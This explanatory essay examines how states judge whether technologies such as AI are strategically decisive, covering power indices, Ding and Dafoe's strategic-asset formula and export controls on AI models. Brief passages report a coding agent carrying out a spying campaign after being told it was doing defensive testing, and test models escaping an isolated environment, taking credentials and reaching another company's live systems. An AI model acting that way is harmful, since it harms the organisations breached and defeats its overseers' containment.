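# AI and the balance of power: why states treat some technologies as strategically decisive

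## What the balance of power is and how technology enters it

In international relations, the balance of power means both the distribution of capabilities among the strongest states and the tendency of states to act against any one of them that threatens to dominate the others. A great power is a state strong enough that other states must take it into account in their plans. Technology matters to the balance of power because it helps make states strong or weak. Governments once asked whether a rival with more battleships, or an earlier start in building them, could dictate to everyone else. They later asked the same about nuclear weapons, and some now ask it about artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that perform tasks that otherwise require human thought. A technology is decisive if having it or using it changes the ranking of the great powers or the rules by which they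 compete.

### Anarchy, balancing and uneven growth

The idea of a balance of power is much older than the academic theory. Rulers of Milan and Florence pursued a balance among the Italian cities in the fifteenth century, and the treaties of Utrecht in 1713 refer to it explicitly. The most influential modern statement is *Theory of International Politics* (1979) by the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz. Waltz began from what scholars call anarchy, which here means only that no authority stands above states. Unlike a citizen who can call the police about a violent neighbour, a state has nobody whose help it can count on, so it must see to its own survival and judge other states by what they could do as well as by what they promise.

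States respond to a threatening rival mainly by arming or finding allies. Britain did both before 1914. It outbuilt Germany in battleships, and it settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. A weak state sometimes joins the stronger side instead, which scholars call bandwagoning.

Anarchy also changes how states judge a bargain. Suppose two rivals each produce 100 units a year, and a trade agreement would raise one of them to 120 and the other to 110. Both would be richer, but the second state would go from parity to producing about 8 per cent less than its rival, and it could not rule out that the rival would spend the difference on weapons. Waltz therefore held that states ask who will gain more, and may turn down a deal that benefits everyone. Robert Powell, in a 1991 article in the *American Political Science Review*, argued that this worry depends on the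 cost of fighting, and that a state can accept the smaller share when war costs so much that even a richer rival would gain nothing by attacking. A technology that changes the cost of war therefore alters how much relative gains matter, even if it leaves every state's wealth unchanged.

Balancing does not always work. William Wohlforth and eight other scholars studied international systems outside modern Europe and found eight in which one state came to dominate anyway, including through Rome's defeat of the kingdoms that succeeded Alexander's empire and the Qin conquest of ancient China. Domination was most likely where the conqueror could administer what it took, so that each conquest added to its strength, and where no new power arrived from outside. A state with a large technological lead will therefore not necessarily provoke a coalition able to stop it.

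Waltz's theory explains why states keep reacting to one another, but explains less about why the distribution of power shifts. *War and Change in World Politics* (Gilpin, 1981) is the usual starting point for that question. It identifies the tendency of states to grow in power at different rates as the most destabilising factor. On this account, an international system is stable as long as no powerful state expects the benefits of changing it to exceed the costs. Political, economic and technological developments then make some states grow faster than others. Borders, trade rules and marks of rank stay as the last settlement left them while the distribution of power changes, until some state finds it worthwhile to press for change. Peaceful adjustment is possible, but historically the main mechanism has been a war over which states will dominate, followed by a peace that fits the new distribution.

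Technology can change that calculation by raising what a state stands to gain from changing the system and lowering the cost of the attempt. Gilpin acknowledged that the theory generalises from history, has not been systematically tested, and cannot predict which change will come or when.

### Two ways to measure power

Gilpin defined power as the military, economic and technological capabilities of states, leaving out morale and leadership as too hard to calculate. That still leaves the problem of how to add soldiers to steel. The most widely used answer is the Composite Index of National Capability, which comes with Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, an academic data set covering 1816 to 2022. The index takes six quantities: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. For each one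 it divides the state's figure by the world total, and it then averages the six shares. A state with 20 per cent of the world's population, 25 per cent of its urban population, 50 per cent of its iron and steel, 30 per cent of its energy use, 15 per cent of its military spending and 10 per cent of its soldiers would score

(20 + 25 + 50 + 30 + 15 + 10) / 6 = 150 / 6 = 25 per cent.

Each quantity counts for a sixth of the score, so one wrong number can distort it badly. An early version of the data gave Russia 15.2 million soldiers in 2000, but the correct figure was about 1 million. When Correlates of War fixed this typing error, Russia's score fell from 0.11 to 0.05.

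A deeper doubt is whether these six quantities are still the right ones. Tellis and co-authors (2000) at RAND, an American research institute, observed that some aggregate indicators had classed the Soviet Union and Iraq as significant powers before the Soviet Union collapsed from within and Iraq proved ineffectual in war. The composite index itself ranked the Soviet Union above the United States for most of the 1980s because of its steel, fuel and army.

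Beckley proposes the best-known alternative in *The Power of Nations*. Gross figures such as population and gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year) are misleading, Beckley argues, because they count a country's assets and ignore its liabilities. A state has to feed, police and protect its people before it can spend anything on competing with other states. As a rough gauge of what remains, Beckley multiplies GDP by GDP per head, which equals GDP squared divided by population. If two countries have the same output but one has four times as many people, the more populous one gets a quarter of the other's score, whereas the composite index would score it higher, other things equal.

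Britain and China in the nineteenth century show how much the choice of measure matters. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that in 1870, in 1990 dollars, China produced about $190 billion and Britain about $100 billion. Output per head was about $530 in China and $3,190 in Britain. Measured by GDP alone, China was nearly twice as strong. Multiplying GDP by output per head makes Britain more than three times as strong, which fits the events better. Britain had beaten China in two wars since 1839, and British and French troops entered Beijing during the second. The composite index falls between these two measures. Britain's coal and iron kept it ahead, but China's huge population and army gave it a high score despite these defeats.

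The two measures also disagree about the present rivalry. China passed the United States on the composite index in the 1990s, but the United States remains well ahead on Beckley's measure. Beckley's formula has weaknesses too, since there is no particular reason to weight its two factors equally and it includes no military data, but it is the better guide to the cases above.

Neither measure includes AI or any other specific technology. AI can affect a country's score only indirectly, and sometimes in misleading ways. A country's score on Beckley's measure would rise once AI had raised its output, which might take many years. On the composite index, a new data centre (a building full of computers that train or run AI) adds to energy consumption as soon as it opens, even if people get little use out of it. An army that replaced half its soldiers with autonomous drones for the same money might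 fight far better, but its country's score on the index would fall because the index counts military personnel.

### What there is to count in AI

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training, in which an automatic procedure runs through very large amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its output. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so that anyone with the hardware can run it. Economists also discuss AI as a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, improves many industries, but only after many follow-on inventions. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) point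 out that the main theories of military innovation deal with narrower technologies, such as nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers, although general-purpose technologies arguably have more profound military effects.

Compute is an appealing measure of national strength because models have tended to improve at predictable rates as developers used more computing power and data and built larger models, a pattern called scaling laws. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal uses figures on models and computing power to describe a world with two dominant states. In 2024 the United States produced 40 notable models, China 15 and Europe three. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the combined performance of the world's clusters of graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work, and China had 15 per cent.

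Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, propose an index of national power in AI. It would measure a country's total compute and the number of frontier models available to it in the newest generation, the last three generations and all generations so far. A second figure would give the share of that compute and of those models that the country controls independently. The approach is based on air power, where a state that can buy fighter aircraft but cannot build them depends on its supplier, however good the aircraft are. Clancy and Naugle call their measures notional and have not yet calculated them for any country.

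Such counts are useful, but they measure inputs, which do not guarantee power, as the Soviet Union's large steel output showed. They also credit states with resources that firms own. According to Segal, private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, compared with roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Early in 2026 the Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, even though American forces were using the company's model in operations in Iran. A chip in the United States adds to American power only to the extent that the government can direct its use or benefits from what its owner does with it.

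### Important, strategic and decisive

The claim that AI is vital to national power can mean any of three things, and it is easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

The weakest claim about a technology is that it is important, meaning that it has a large effect on wealth or military strength. Basic medical research is important in this sense, but its results spread easily to rivals, so it does little to change any state's rank.

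In *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020), Ding and Dafoe call an asset "strategic" only if it needs the state's attention, meaning that it has important effects on national rivalry that firms and military services will not sufficiently address on their own. Even nuclear weapons may rank low by that standard, because governments already attend to them so closely.

Nuclear weapons, however, changed the rules of great-power competition, which makes them a strong candidate for the third description, decisive. By contrast, a government might have excellent reasons to stockpile an obscure industrial mineral with a single foreign supplier, but no quantity of it would turn a middling state into a great power.

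These claims need different evidence when applied to AI. Heavy private investment suggests that firms consider AI important. If those firms spend too little on protecting their models from foreign theft because the country would bear much of the loss, the state has a reason to step in. Neither would show whether AI will move any state up or down the ranking.

### Does the technology decide?

Calling a technology decisive can suggest that the technology alone determines the outcome. Technological determinism is the family of views on which technology develops largely by its own momentum and society adjusts to it. The strong versions have a poor record. Karl Marx, for example, expected railways to dissolve the caste system in India, but caste survived them. Military history is especially prone to determinism. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians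 can tacitly fall into determinist explanations without defending determinism as a position.

The standard reply is that a technology's effects depend on institutions. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) applies this to AI, arguing that its economic and geopolitical results depend on the institutions that govern infrastructure, markets, employment and dependence between countries. On this view, two states with identical models and chips could end up in quite different positions.

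That seems right, but it leaves out what happens to a state whose institutions use a technology poorly while its rivals use it well. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that competition among states makes leaders more willing to enact policies that speed adoption, because a country that falls behind becomes vulnerable to attack or coercion. This allows a more defensible form of technological determinism, in which the technology doesn't force any one government to adopt it, but those that don't are at a disadvantage against their rivals, and over several decades most of the surviving states come to look alike.

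East Asia in the nineteenth century supports both sides. China and Japan each faced Western steam warships that they could not keep away, and in that sense neither had a choice about industrial warfare, but they responded very differently. After 1868 Japan's new government rebuilt its army, tax system and schools. China's rulers bought ships and built arsenals but changed much less of the state, and Japan defeated China in the war of 1894–95. The two countries' institutions played a large part in determining which of them rose.

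A technology could change the ranking or the rules in several ways, and more than one can operate at a time. It can make one economy grow faster than the others, which eventually pays for everything else. It can make armed forces more effective, though only some will have the money and flexibility to reorganise around it. It can change deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening an unacceptable response. A small nuclear arsenal may deter attacks on a state while barely changing its score on either measure of power. An early lead can grow if the technology helps its owner improve it further, and at the extreme other states might never be able to catch up. Or the technology may depend on a scarce input, such as a fuel or an advanced chip, and whoever controls the supply can threaten to cut it off. Governments usually have to act before they know which of these effects a technology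 will have, so their beliefs about it can start an arms race or an alliance well before it has changed anything.

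## The test for whether an asset is strategic

Governments need a way to choose which technologies to worry about before they know what those technologies will do. Military usefulness is a poor guide because almost everything has some. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev reportedly mocked Western embargo lists by suggesting that they should cover buttons, since soldiers cannot fire a rifle while holding up their trousers.

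Ding and Dafoe define a strategic asset as one that firms and military services will not sufficiently attend to on their own. The definition comes from a fuller theory, published in the journal *Security Studies* in 2021, of when governments should treat something as strategic, regardless of whether they do. The theory centers on externalities, which are costs or benefits of an activity that fall on others and that the actor therefore ignores. A factory that pollutes a river creates an externality, and so does a company that trains engineers who later work for its competitors.

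### Importance, externality and nationalization

Ding and Dafoe express the theory as a formula:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's military and economic value. Externality is the extent to which the costs and benefits fall outside the firm or military service that makes the decisions. Nationalization is the degree to which those outside effects stay with the country and its allies instead of reaching its rivals. The term does not refer to state ownership here.

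The factors multiply because each one scales the others. Suppose an asset is worth 100 to a country, the firms that make it ignore 70 per cent of that value, and 80 per cent of what they ignore would stay in the country. The firms then ignore 100 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 of value that the country would keep. If any factor is zero, the state has no strategic reason to step in, however high the other two are. The scores in this table are illustrative, but they show how much the result depends on multiplying the factors instead of adding them.

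| Asset | Importance | Externality | Nationalization | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine guns in 1914 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.02 |
| Basic medical research | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.08 |
| Aircraft engines | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.45 |

When the test's factors are multiplied, medical research scores less than a fifth as high as aircraft engines, because rivals can also read the published research. If the factors were added instead, it would score almost as high as the engines.

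Machine guns score low even though they dominated the battlefields of 1914. An army that buys them gets the benefit of their firepower, so it has a strong incentive to buy enough. No country could keep the technology to itself, either. Hiram Maxim built the first fully automatic machine gun in London in the 1880s, and by 1914 the British, German and Russian armies all had guns derived from it.

An organisation can neglect a weapon through habit or bad judgement, even when it would get the whole benefit. The British army went to war with only two machine guns per battalion and added more after heavy losses. The formula does not capture this kind of failure because an externality is a problem of incentives.

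### Three ways for an externality to arise

Ding and Dafoe distinguish three logics by which an asset can become strategic, which they call cumulative, infrastructure and dependency.

The cumulative logic applies where barriers to entry are high, as in aircraft engines. Blades in the hottest part of a jet engine work in gas hotter than the melting point of their own metal, and companies learn to make them reliable through decades of testing and repairs. Each engine brings in money and experience for the next one, while a newcomer faces many years of losses before it can sell anything competitive. Private investors may refuse to wait that long even if their country would gain in the end. Owners of an established producer who are deciding whether to leave the business count their own losses, but not the air force's loss of a supplier or the cost of recreating the skills later.

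Economists worked out part of this argument in the 1980s as strategic trade theory. Paul Krugman explained the work of James Brander and Barbara Spencer with an example in which Boeing and Airbus each decide whether to build a new airliner for a market with room for only one. A company that builds alone earns 100, but if both build, each loses 5. If Boeing has a head start, it builds and Airbus stays out. If European governments promise Airbus a subsidy of 10, however, Airbus would make 5 even with Boeing in the market. Airbus will therefore build whatever Boeing does, and Boeing does better to withdraw. Airbus then earns 110, of which 10 is taxpayers' money, so Europe is 100 better off.

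If Washington offers Boeing the same subsidy, both companies build and report a profit of 5, but each government has paid 10, so each side is 5 worse off than if neither company had built. A government can therefore be right that an industry has high barriers to entry and still lose money by subsidizing it, if a rival government follows the same reasoning.

Under the infrastructure logic, an asset's benefits spread through an economy or a set of armed forces, and its developer cannot charge for most of them. Railways, electricity and radar are examples. Suppose a company could spend 10 on a control system that would earn it 6 and save other firms 20. The company would lose 4, so it will not go ahead, although the total gain would be 16. An economist would see a case for public money here, but whether the system is strategic depends on how much of the 20 stays in the home country. If half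 of it goes to firms in a rival country, the home economy gains 6 and the rival gains 10. On these numbers, the home country pulls ahead only if it keeps more than 60 per cent of the spillover. The formula accounts for Waltz's worry about relative gains through the nationalization factor.

The dependency logic concerns supplies that somebody can cut off. Oil is the familiar case, and nitrates for explosives were another before the First World War. An import creates this kind of dependency only if the supplier is hard to replace and users have no adequate substitute. A manufacturer will weigh a supplier's lower price against its own losses if deliveries stop. It has little reason to consider the harm to an air force that could no longer repair its aircraft, or the concessions diplomats might have to make to restore deliveries. Purchases that are sensible for each firm can therefore combine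 to leave the country exposed.

The same asset can be strategic for different states under different logics. China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with engines from an American-French joint venture. The United States has a lead in such engines that is worth protecting, while China depends on them, as it found in 2025 when Washington briefly suspended some licences to supply them.

The remedy depends on which logic is at work, and remedies can conflict. A government may subsidise a producer to help it overcome a barrier to entry, pay for shared standards and training so that a technology spreads, or build a stockpile in case supply is cut off. Export bans may protect a lead, but they also take away sales that would have paid for research, and they slow the technology's spread among allies.

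### What the older tests missed

Ding and Dafoe propose their theory to replace three older ways of deciding what is strategic. The most common is military significance, which Western governments used when they embargoed exports to the Soviet bloc. This criterion accounts for importance but not the other factors, so it gives no grounds for excluding Khrushchev's buttons, or for refusing a general who wants every weapon on the list.

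Another tradition defines a good as strategic if a country cannot replace it. This is close to the dependency logic, but goods that seem irreplaceable can often be replaced. The economist Mancur Olson studied British food supplies during the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars, and found that Britain coped with blockade far better than its dependence on imported food suggested, because farmers ploughed up pasture and people changed their diets. Substitutability also has little to do with spillovers, since a country might easily buy a technology elsewhere and still lose a great deal by not having the industry at home.

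Strategic trade theory covers entry barriers and spillovers, but it measures their effects in national income. Michael Boskin, who chaired President George H. W. Bush's Council of Economic Advisers, supposedly said that it made no difference whether a country produced potato chips or computer chips, though he denied it. Strategic trade theorists would have disagreed on economic grounds, since the two industries differ in profits and spillovers. They would have had less to say about the use of computer chips in missile programmes.

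The idea of a security externality predates Ding and Dafoe. Aggarwal and Reddie (2025), in *New economic statecraft and global technology conflicts*, trace it to a 1993 article by Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield, which argued that trade with an adversary makes it richer and therefore more dangerous. They also cite Marc Busch's 1999 finding that governments are most likely to intervene when a technology's benefits stay mostly inside the national economy, a condition very close to what Ding and Dafoe call nationalization. Ding and Dafoe added a way to combine these ideas and compare assets.

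### The technology rivalry with Japan

Their main historical case is the American alarm about Japan in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Japanese companies overtook American ones in world semiconductor sales in the mid-1980s. In 1989 the politician Shintaro Ishihara wrote that Japan could upset the military balance by selling its chips to the Soviet Union instead of the United States. American officials responded by drawing up lists of important technologies. The Pentagon named 22 critical technologies in 1989, including machine intelligence, the Commerce Department named 12 emerging ones in 1990, and a White House panel named another 22 in 1991. The lists had so many entries, and such broad reasons for including them, that they were little help in deciding what to do first.

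Even the evidence that the country was losing depended on what officials counted. In 1986 the United States appeared to run its first trade deficit in high technology. That figure came from a method that classed whole industries as high-tech based on how much research they did, then counted everything those industries sold, including their simplest products. Government statisticians later reviewed the same trade product by product, counted only products that embodied advanced technology, and found a surplus.

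Ding and Dafoe use the formula to identify two kinds of mistake in the American reaction. One is the false positive, an asset that officials treated as strategic although it scores low. Their example is machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts. Imports had taken around half of the American market by 1986, and the industry had petitioned for protection on grounds of national security. The Reagan administration persuaded Japan and Taiwan to limit their sales for five years. No one can build a tank or an aircraft without machine tools, but Japan, West Germany, Switzerland and others made good ones, and most of these countries were American allies. Factories that bought the imports also became more productive. It is hard to find an externality that justified making the tools more expensive.

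Machine tools look different as exports, however. In 1987 the public learned that Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, had illegally sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines for shaping ship propellers, which American officials blamed for making Soviet submarines quieter. The company earned a few million dollars, while Japan's allies faced a large bill for hunting submarines. This is the kind of externality Ding and Dafoe describe. The verdict on machine tools is sound for deciding whether to keep Japanese machines out of the United States, but a government deciding whether to let the most precise ones into the Soviet Union should have reached a different answer. A single score for the whole industry would hide this difference.

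The false negatives are assets that scored high but got too little attention. Avtex Fibers made rayon, mostly for clothing, at a plant in Front Royal, Virginia. In 1988 it announced that it would close, after years of losing business to imports and newer fibres. Avtex turned out to be the only qualified source of the rayon that manufacturers turned into carbon for the nozzles of the space shuttle's booster rockets and of several missiles. Testing and approving a replacement would take years. NASA and the Pentagon hurriedly arranged contracts worth tens of millions of dollars to restart the plant, and built up a stock of the rayon before the plant shut for good in 1989, when Virginia withdrew its permit to discharge waste.

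Rayon dates from the nineteenth century, so no sensible list of advanced technologies would have included it. Avtex was a domestic supplier whose owners based their decision on the textile market, and the harm to the missile programmes did not appear in their accounts. This is the best evidence for the formula, because looking for military significance or technical sophistication would not have led anyone to Front Royal in time.

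Ding and Dafoe's other false negative is military software, where the infrastructure logic explains the neglect. In the 1970s American defence programmes used more than 450 programming languages and dialects. Each office was responsible for its own weapon and had no reason to pay for tools that others could reuse. The Pentagon tried to impose a common language, Ada, in the 1980s. In 1987 an advisory panel led by Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's main operating system, concluded that the biggest problems in military software were managerial, not technical. Nobody's budget depended on solving the problem, but officials had noticed it and included software production on the Pentagon's 1989 list, so "false negative" may be a little strong.

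Ding and Dafoe say that the case illustrates their theory but does not prove it. They chose an episode whose outcome they knew, and Japan's long stagnation after 1991 makes nearly every fear from the 1980s look exaggerated under any test. None of the factors has an agreed scale either, so two analysts could score machine tools quite differently and neither could show the other to be wrong. A real test would need scores recorded in advance, for assets not picked for the purpose.

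### AI in 2021 and in 2026

AI is the hardest case for the theory, and Ding and Dafoe found that all three logics apply to it. There are barriers to entry because a leading developer can use its data, computing power and skilled staff to stay ahead. There are spillovers because developers capture only part of what other industries gain from using AI. Most countries also depend on foreigners for some inputs, notably advanced chips. Ding and Dafoe judged the infrastructure logic, which concerns spillovers, to be the most central and thought that dependency got too much attention. On that view, a government focused on threats to its chip supply could neglect the larger question of whether its hospitals, factories and armed forces are learning to use AI.

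Connor Wright, who summarised *The Logic of Strategic Assets* for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in July 2021, wrote that AI was less strategic than readers might think. That is a fair warning against using "strategic" loosely, but AI's score under the formula can rise, and several of the facts behind the 2021 rating have changed.

The view of dependency has held up least well, because the concern in 2021 was mainly about inputs. Few people expected a government to cut off foreign customers' access to a finished model they were already using. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order applied to foreigners anywhere in the world, including the company's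 own employees. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it an unprecedented use of export-control law, which had covered transfers of sensitive technology and was now applied to simply using a model.

According to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Anthropic then disabled the models for everybody because it could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones. Businesses and government offices in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to such models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that everyone outside the United States and China must now treat it as something a foreign government can revoke.

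Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) records that the department withdrew the order on 30 June, so the interruption lasted less than three weeks. It also hurt American customers, which suggests the measure was a clumsy form of leverage. But a customer in London or Seoul now has to plan for a cut-off that would have sounded far-fetched in 2021, and no individual customer will pay for a national alternative. By Ding and Dafoe's own criteria, dependency therefore deserves more weight than they gave it.

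The evidence for the cumulative logic is mixed. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training the most advanced models has grown by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run them. Five years of such growth would multiply the cost by at least 32, and by more than 500 at the upper end, an increase few governments could afford.

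Following in AI is much cheaper than leading. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), reports that open models consistently come within reach of the frontier in months, and calls this the main reason second-tier states still have access to advanced AI. It also notes that one or two companies control several layers of AI's supply chain, with no alternative in sight. The barriers to entry therefore seem higher for AI's inputs than for the models themselves.

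A British and American government assessment in July 2026 gives some idea of the gap between open and closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a simulated company network where a full intrusion took 32 steps. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, while the top American models completed 28.5. It finished the whole intrusion in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. A harder exercise was to turn 41 known flaws in a widely used piece of browser software into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved complete control, while the most capable closed models did so about 20 times. The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller difference. A state relying on the open model would have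 been well behind in July, but it would have had a tool that could sometimes break into a weakly defended network unaided, and that no foreign government could withdraw.

Nationalization has also become harder to judge. An AI company that sells access over the internet may be giving its country's advantage to anyone with an account. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used its coding agent, a program that carries out software tasks with little supervision, to spy on roughly thirty organisations. The operators told the agent it was doing defensive testing, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In this case a rival benefited from an American frontier model without training or stealing one. The export order of June 2026 could be read as a crude attempt to raise the nationalization factor by decree.

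The infrastructure logic rests on the premise that firms will invest too little in AI. That premise is difficult to apply to building models, given how much private money Segal found going into American AI. It fits security better, because the benefits of spending on security go to other people. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment it believed to be isolated. The models, running with reduced safeguards, obtained credentials, found a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts models and data. Woodward and Rogoyski blame OpenAI's decisions rather than any intent in the models, which had been instructed to find routes through a computer system.

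Part of the harm from OpenAI's weak containment fell on Hugging Face, so the externality was large. But it was hardly national, because models that escape a test can land on a computer in any country. The formula gives even a serious problem like this a low score, because better containment would help rivals about as much as it helped the country that paid for it. This is a reason for safety rules, and perhaps international ones, but it does not make containment a strategic asset. Officials who want money for AI safety may be tempted to call it strategic anyway, as many people did with their favourite technologies in the 1980s.

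### Rival tests and later ones

Aggarwal and Reddie think theories of this type are too narrow because they tend to emphasise one dimension, such as security externalities or domestic politics, and miss how these combine. They propose that five factors together determine whether a state intervenes: market conditions, domestic politics, the characteristics of the technology, international regimes (the agreements and institutions that bind states) and the wider geopolitical contest.

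Aggarwal and Reddie's model would explain the protection of machine tools more easily than Ding and Dafoe's, because it takes industry lobbying into account. But the two theories have different purposes. Aggarwal and Reddie want to explain what governments do, and an adviser who used their five factors to decide what a government *should* do would recommend whatever the lobbies were already getting. The influence of lobbies is less of an objection to Ding and Dafoe's formula than to the assumption that states will follow it once they understand it.

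Russell and McGravey (2025), in *Digital oil*, argue that American policy on chips and AI should take oil, not nuclear technology, as its model, because private companies dominate the industry and its supply chains are vulnerable. Their argument gives dependency much of the weight that Ding and Dafoe's 2021 rating gave to spillovers. Events since 2021 support Russell and McGravey on chips and access to models. But oil is a poor guide to the rest of AI, because burning a barrel uses it up, while any number of people can run copies of a published model.

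The formula also has a practical gap because it measures how much is at stake for a country but not whether the country can do anything about it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* proposes a framework that considers both. It combines exposure (how dependent a country is and how hard it would be to switch), strategic importance, and feasibility (whether the country could realistically build its own capacity, find other suppliers or influence the market). Most economies outside the United States and China are too small to achieve autonomy in every layer of technology, so the European Policy Centre's *The critical in critical technologies* recommends that they ask which dependencies are critical instead of which sectors are strategic. They would judge each dependency by how far they trust the supplier, whether they could replace the supplier and how much control they have.

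The US government had still not adopted such a test in 2024, three decades after the lists of critical technologies. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, observed that year that the government had no strategic framework for deciding which emerging technologies to promote or protect, even as the debate spread from computing, biotechnology and clean energy to the data security of cars.

A middle-sized country would budget quite differently depending on which test it used. Frontier AI would score very high on Ding and Dafoe's formula almost anywhere, which might lead a government to train its own frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski think only a handful of states can match the leaders' pace. They recommend negotiating guarantees of access, keeping open-weight models in reserve, pooling resources with neighbours and securing domestic control over inference, which means running models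 that others have already trained.

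## How general-purpose technologies shift economic power

Some scholars hold that a new technology mainly enriches the state whose companies make it and sell it abroad. Others think most of the gain goes to the state that uses it in the most workplaces, whoever invented it. A government choosing between training its own frontier model and running models trained by others is, perhaps unknowingly, taking a side in this older argument.

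### Making a technology or using it

The political scientists George Modelski and William Thompson developed the first view most fully in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996). A leading sector is a new industry that grows much faster than the rest of the economy, such as cotton in the 1780s or cars in the 1920s. The firms that pioneer it have few competitors at first, so they can charge well above cost and export worldwide. Their profits pay for more innovation and, through taxes and loans, for a navy that protects the country's trade. Rivals eventually copy the industry, the profits shrink, and the contest starts again with the next cluster of inventions. Modelski and Thompson identified nineteen such waves, beginning in Song China in the tenth century.

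Jeffrey Ding, who also helped devise the strategic-assets formula, defends the second view in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a single industry is usually too small to lift an economy above its rivals, while a general-purpose technology can raise productivity almost everywhere. An industry that makes up 4 per cent of an economy and improves its productivity by 10 per cent a year adds about 0.4 percentage points to national growth. A technology that improves productivity by only 2 per cent a year across 60 per cent of the economy adds 1.2 points.

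Ding argues that diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, depends more on ordinary engineers than on brilliant inventors, because someone has to adapt the new machine differently for a brewery, a print shop or a railway yard. He calls the schools, professional societies and training systems that produce these engineers "skill infrastructure".

The two theories also differ about timing. Monopoly profits are highest early, before anyone has copied the industry, while the gains from diffusion come late, as they did with factory electrification. The first owners to electrify often replaced a steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts that drove the machines, so they gained little. Ding and Dafoe note that the main productivity benefits came only once each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of lining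 them up along a shaft. American factories got about 5 per cent of their mechanical power from electric motors in 1899 and passed half only around 1920.

In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply by Ding, the reviewers mostly welcome this shift in focus from inventing technologies to using them. They are less sure that it explains the cases or that a government could act on it.

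### How much extra growth it takes

Differences in growth change the ranking of states slowly unless they are large. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 3 per cent a year while the other grows by 2. After 20 years the ratio between them is

(1.03 / 1.02)^20 ≈ 1.22

so the faster one is about 22 per cent larger. If it grows by 5 per cent against 2, the ratio is (1.05 / 1.02)^20 ≈ 1.79, and it is about 79 per cent larger.

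In the reply to Drezner and colleagues, Ding put China's GDP at around 65 per cent of America's. If China's GDP then grew at 3 per cent a year and America's at 2 per cent, China's would reach about 79 per cent of America's in 20 years and match it in about 44. If China's grew at 5 per cent instead, it would catch up in about 15 years. If America's grew at 3 per cent and China's at 2 per cent, China's would fall to about 53 per cent of America's in 20 years.

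To shift economic power between two rival countries, a technology has to add roughly one percentage point to one country's annual growth for decades without doing the same for the other. If AI raised growth by two points in both countries, both would be far richer, but the relative size of their economies would hardly change.

### Britain, 1780 to 1840

Cotton is the classic leading sector. British inventors mechanised spinning in the 1760s and 1770s, and by the 1830s cotton goods made up about half of Britain's exports. The government tried to protect this lead, as leading-sector theory would recommend. It barred skilled workmen from emigrating until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843, but many workmen and machines left the country anyway.

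Ding attributes Britain's rise to mechanisation in general, meaning the spread of iron machinery through many trades. Both theories therefore predict Britain's rise, so the rise itself can't show which is right. Evidence on whether productivity rose in a few industries or in many might, but economic historians have disagreed about that for decades. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimated that the fast gains were confined to cotton and a few other industries. Peter Temin objected in 1997 that Britain would then have been importing most other manufactures, but it kept exporting a wide range of them. Crafts and Harley replied with a model in which fast gains in only a few industries could produce the same pattern of trade, and the question remains open.

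The evidence on skills is better. Britain had more millwrights, clockmakers and toolmakers than France, although France had the more impressive scientific schools, including the École Polytechnique, founded in 1794. Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda compared English counties between the 1760s and the 1830s and found that industry grew where wages had been low and mechanical skills high. Literacy, banks and nearness to coal explained little. Apprenticeship probably did more for Britain's early lead than mechanics' institutes and similar societies, many of which held evening lectures for workers. Britain had some 700 of these by about 1850, but most opened after 1820, too late to have caused the lead.

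Steam power is an example of the delay Ding describes. Crafts calculated in 2004 that steam had its greatest effect on British productivity about a century after James Watt's patent of 1769. By then Britain had long been the leading economy, so steam cannot be the general-purpose technology that gave it that lead.

### The United States and Germany, 1870 to 1914

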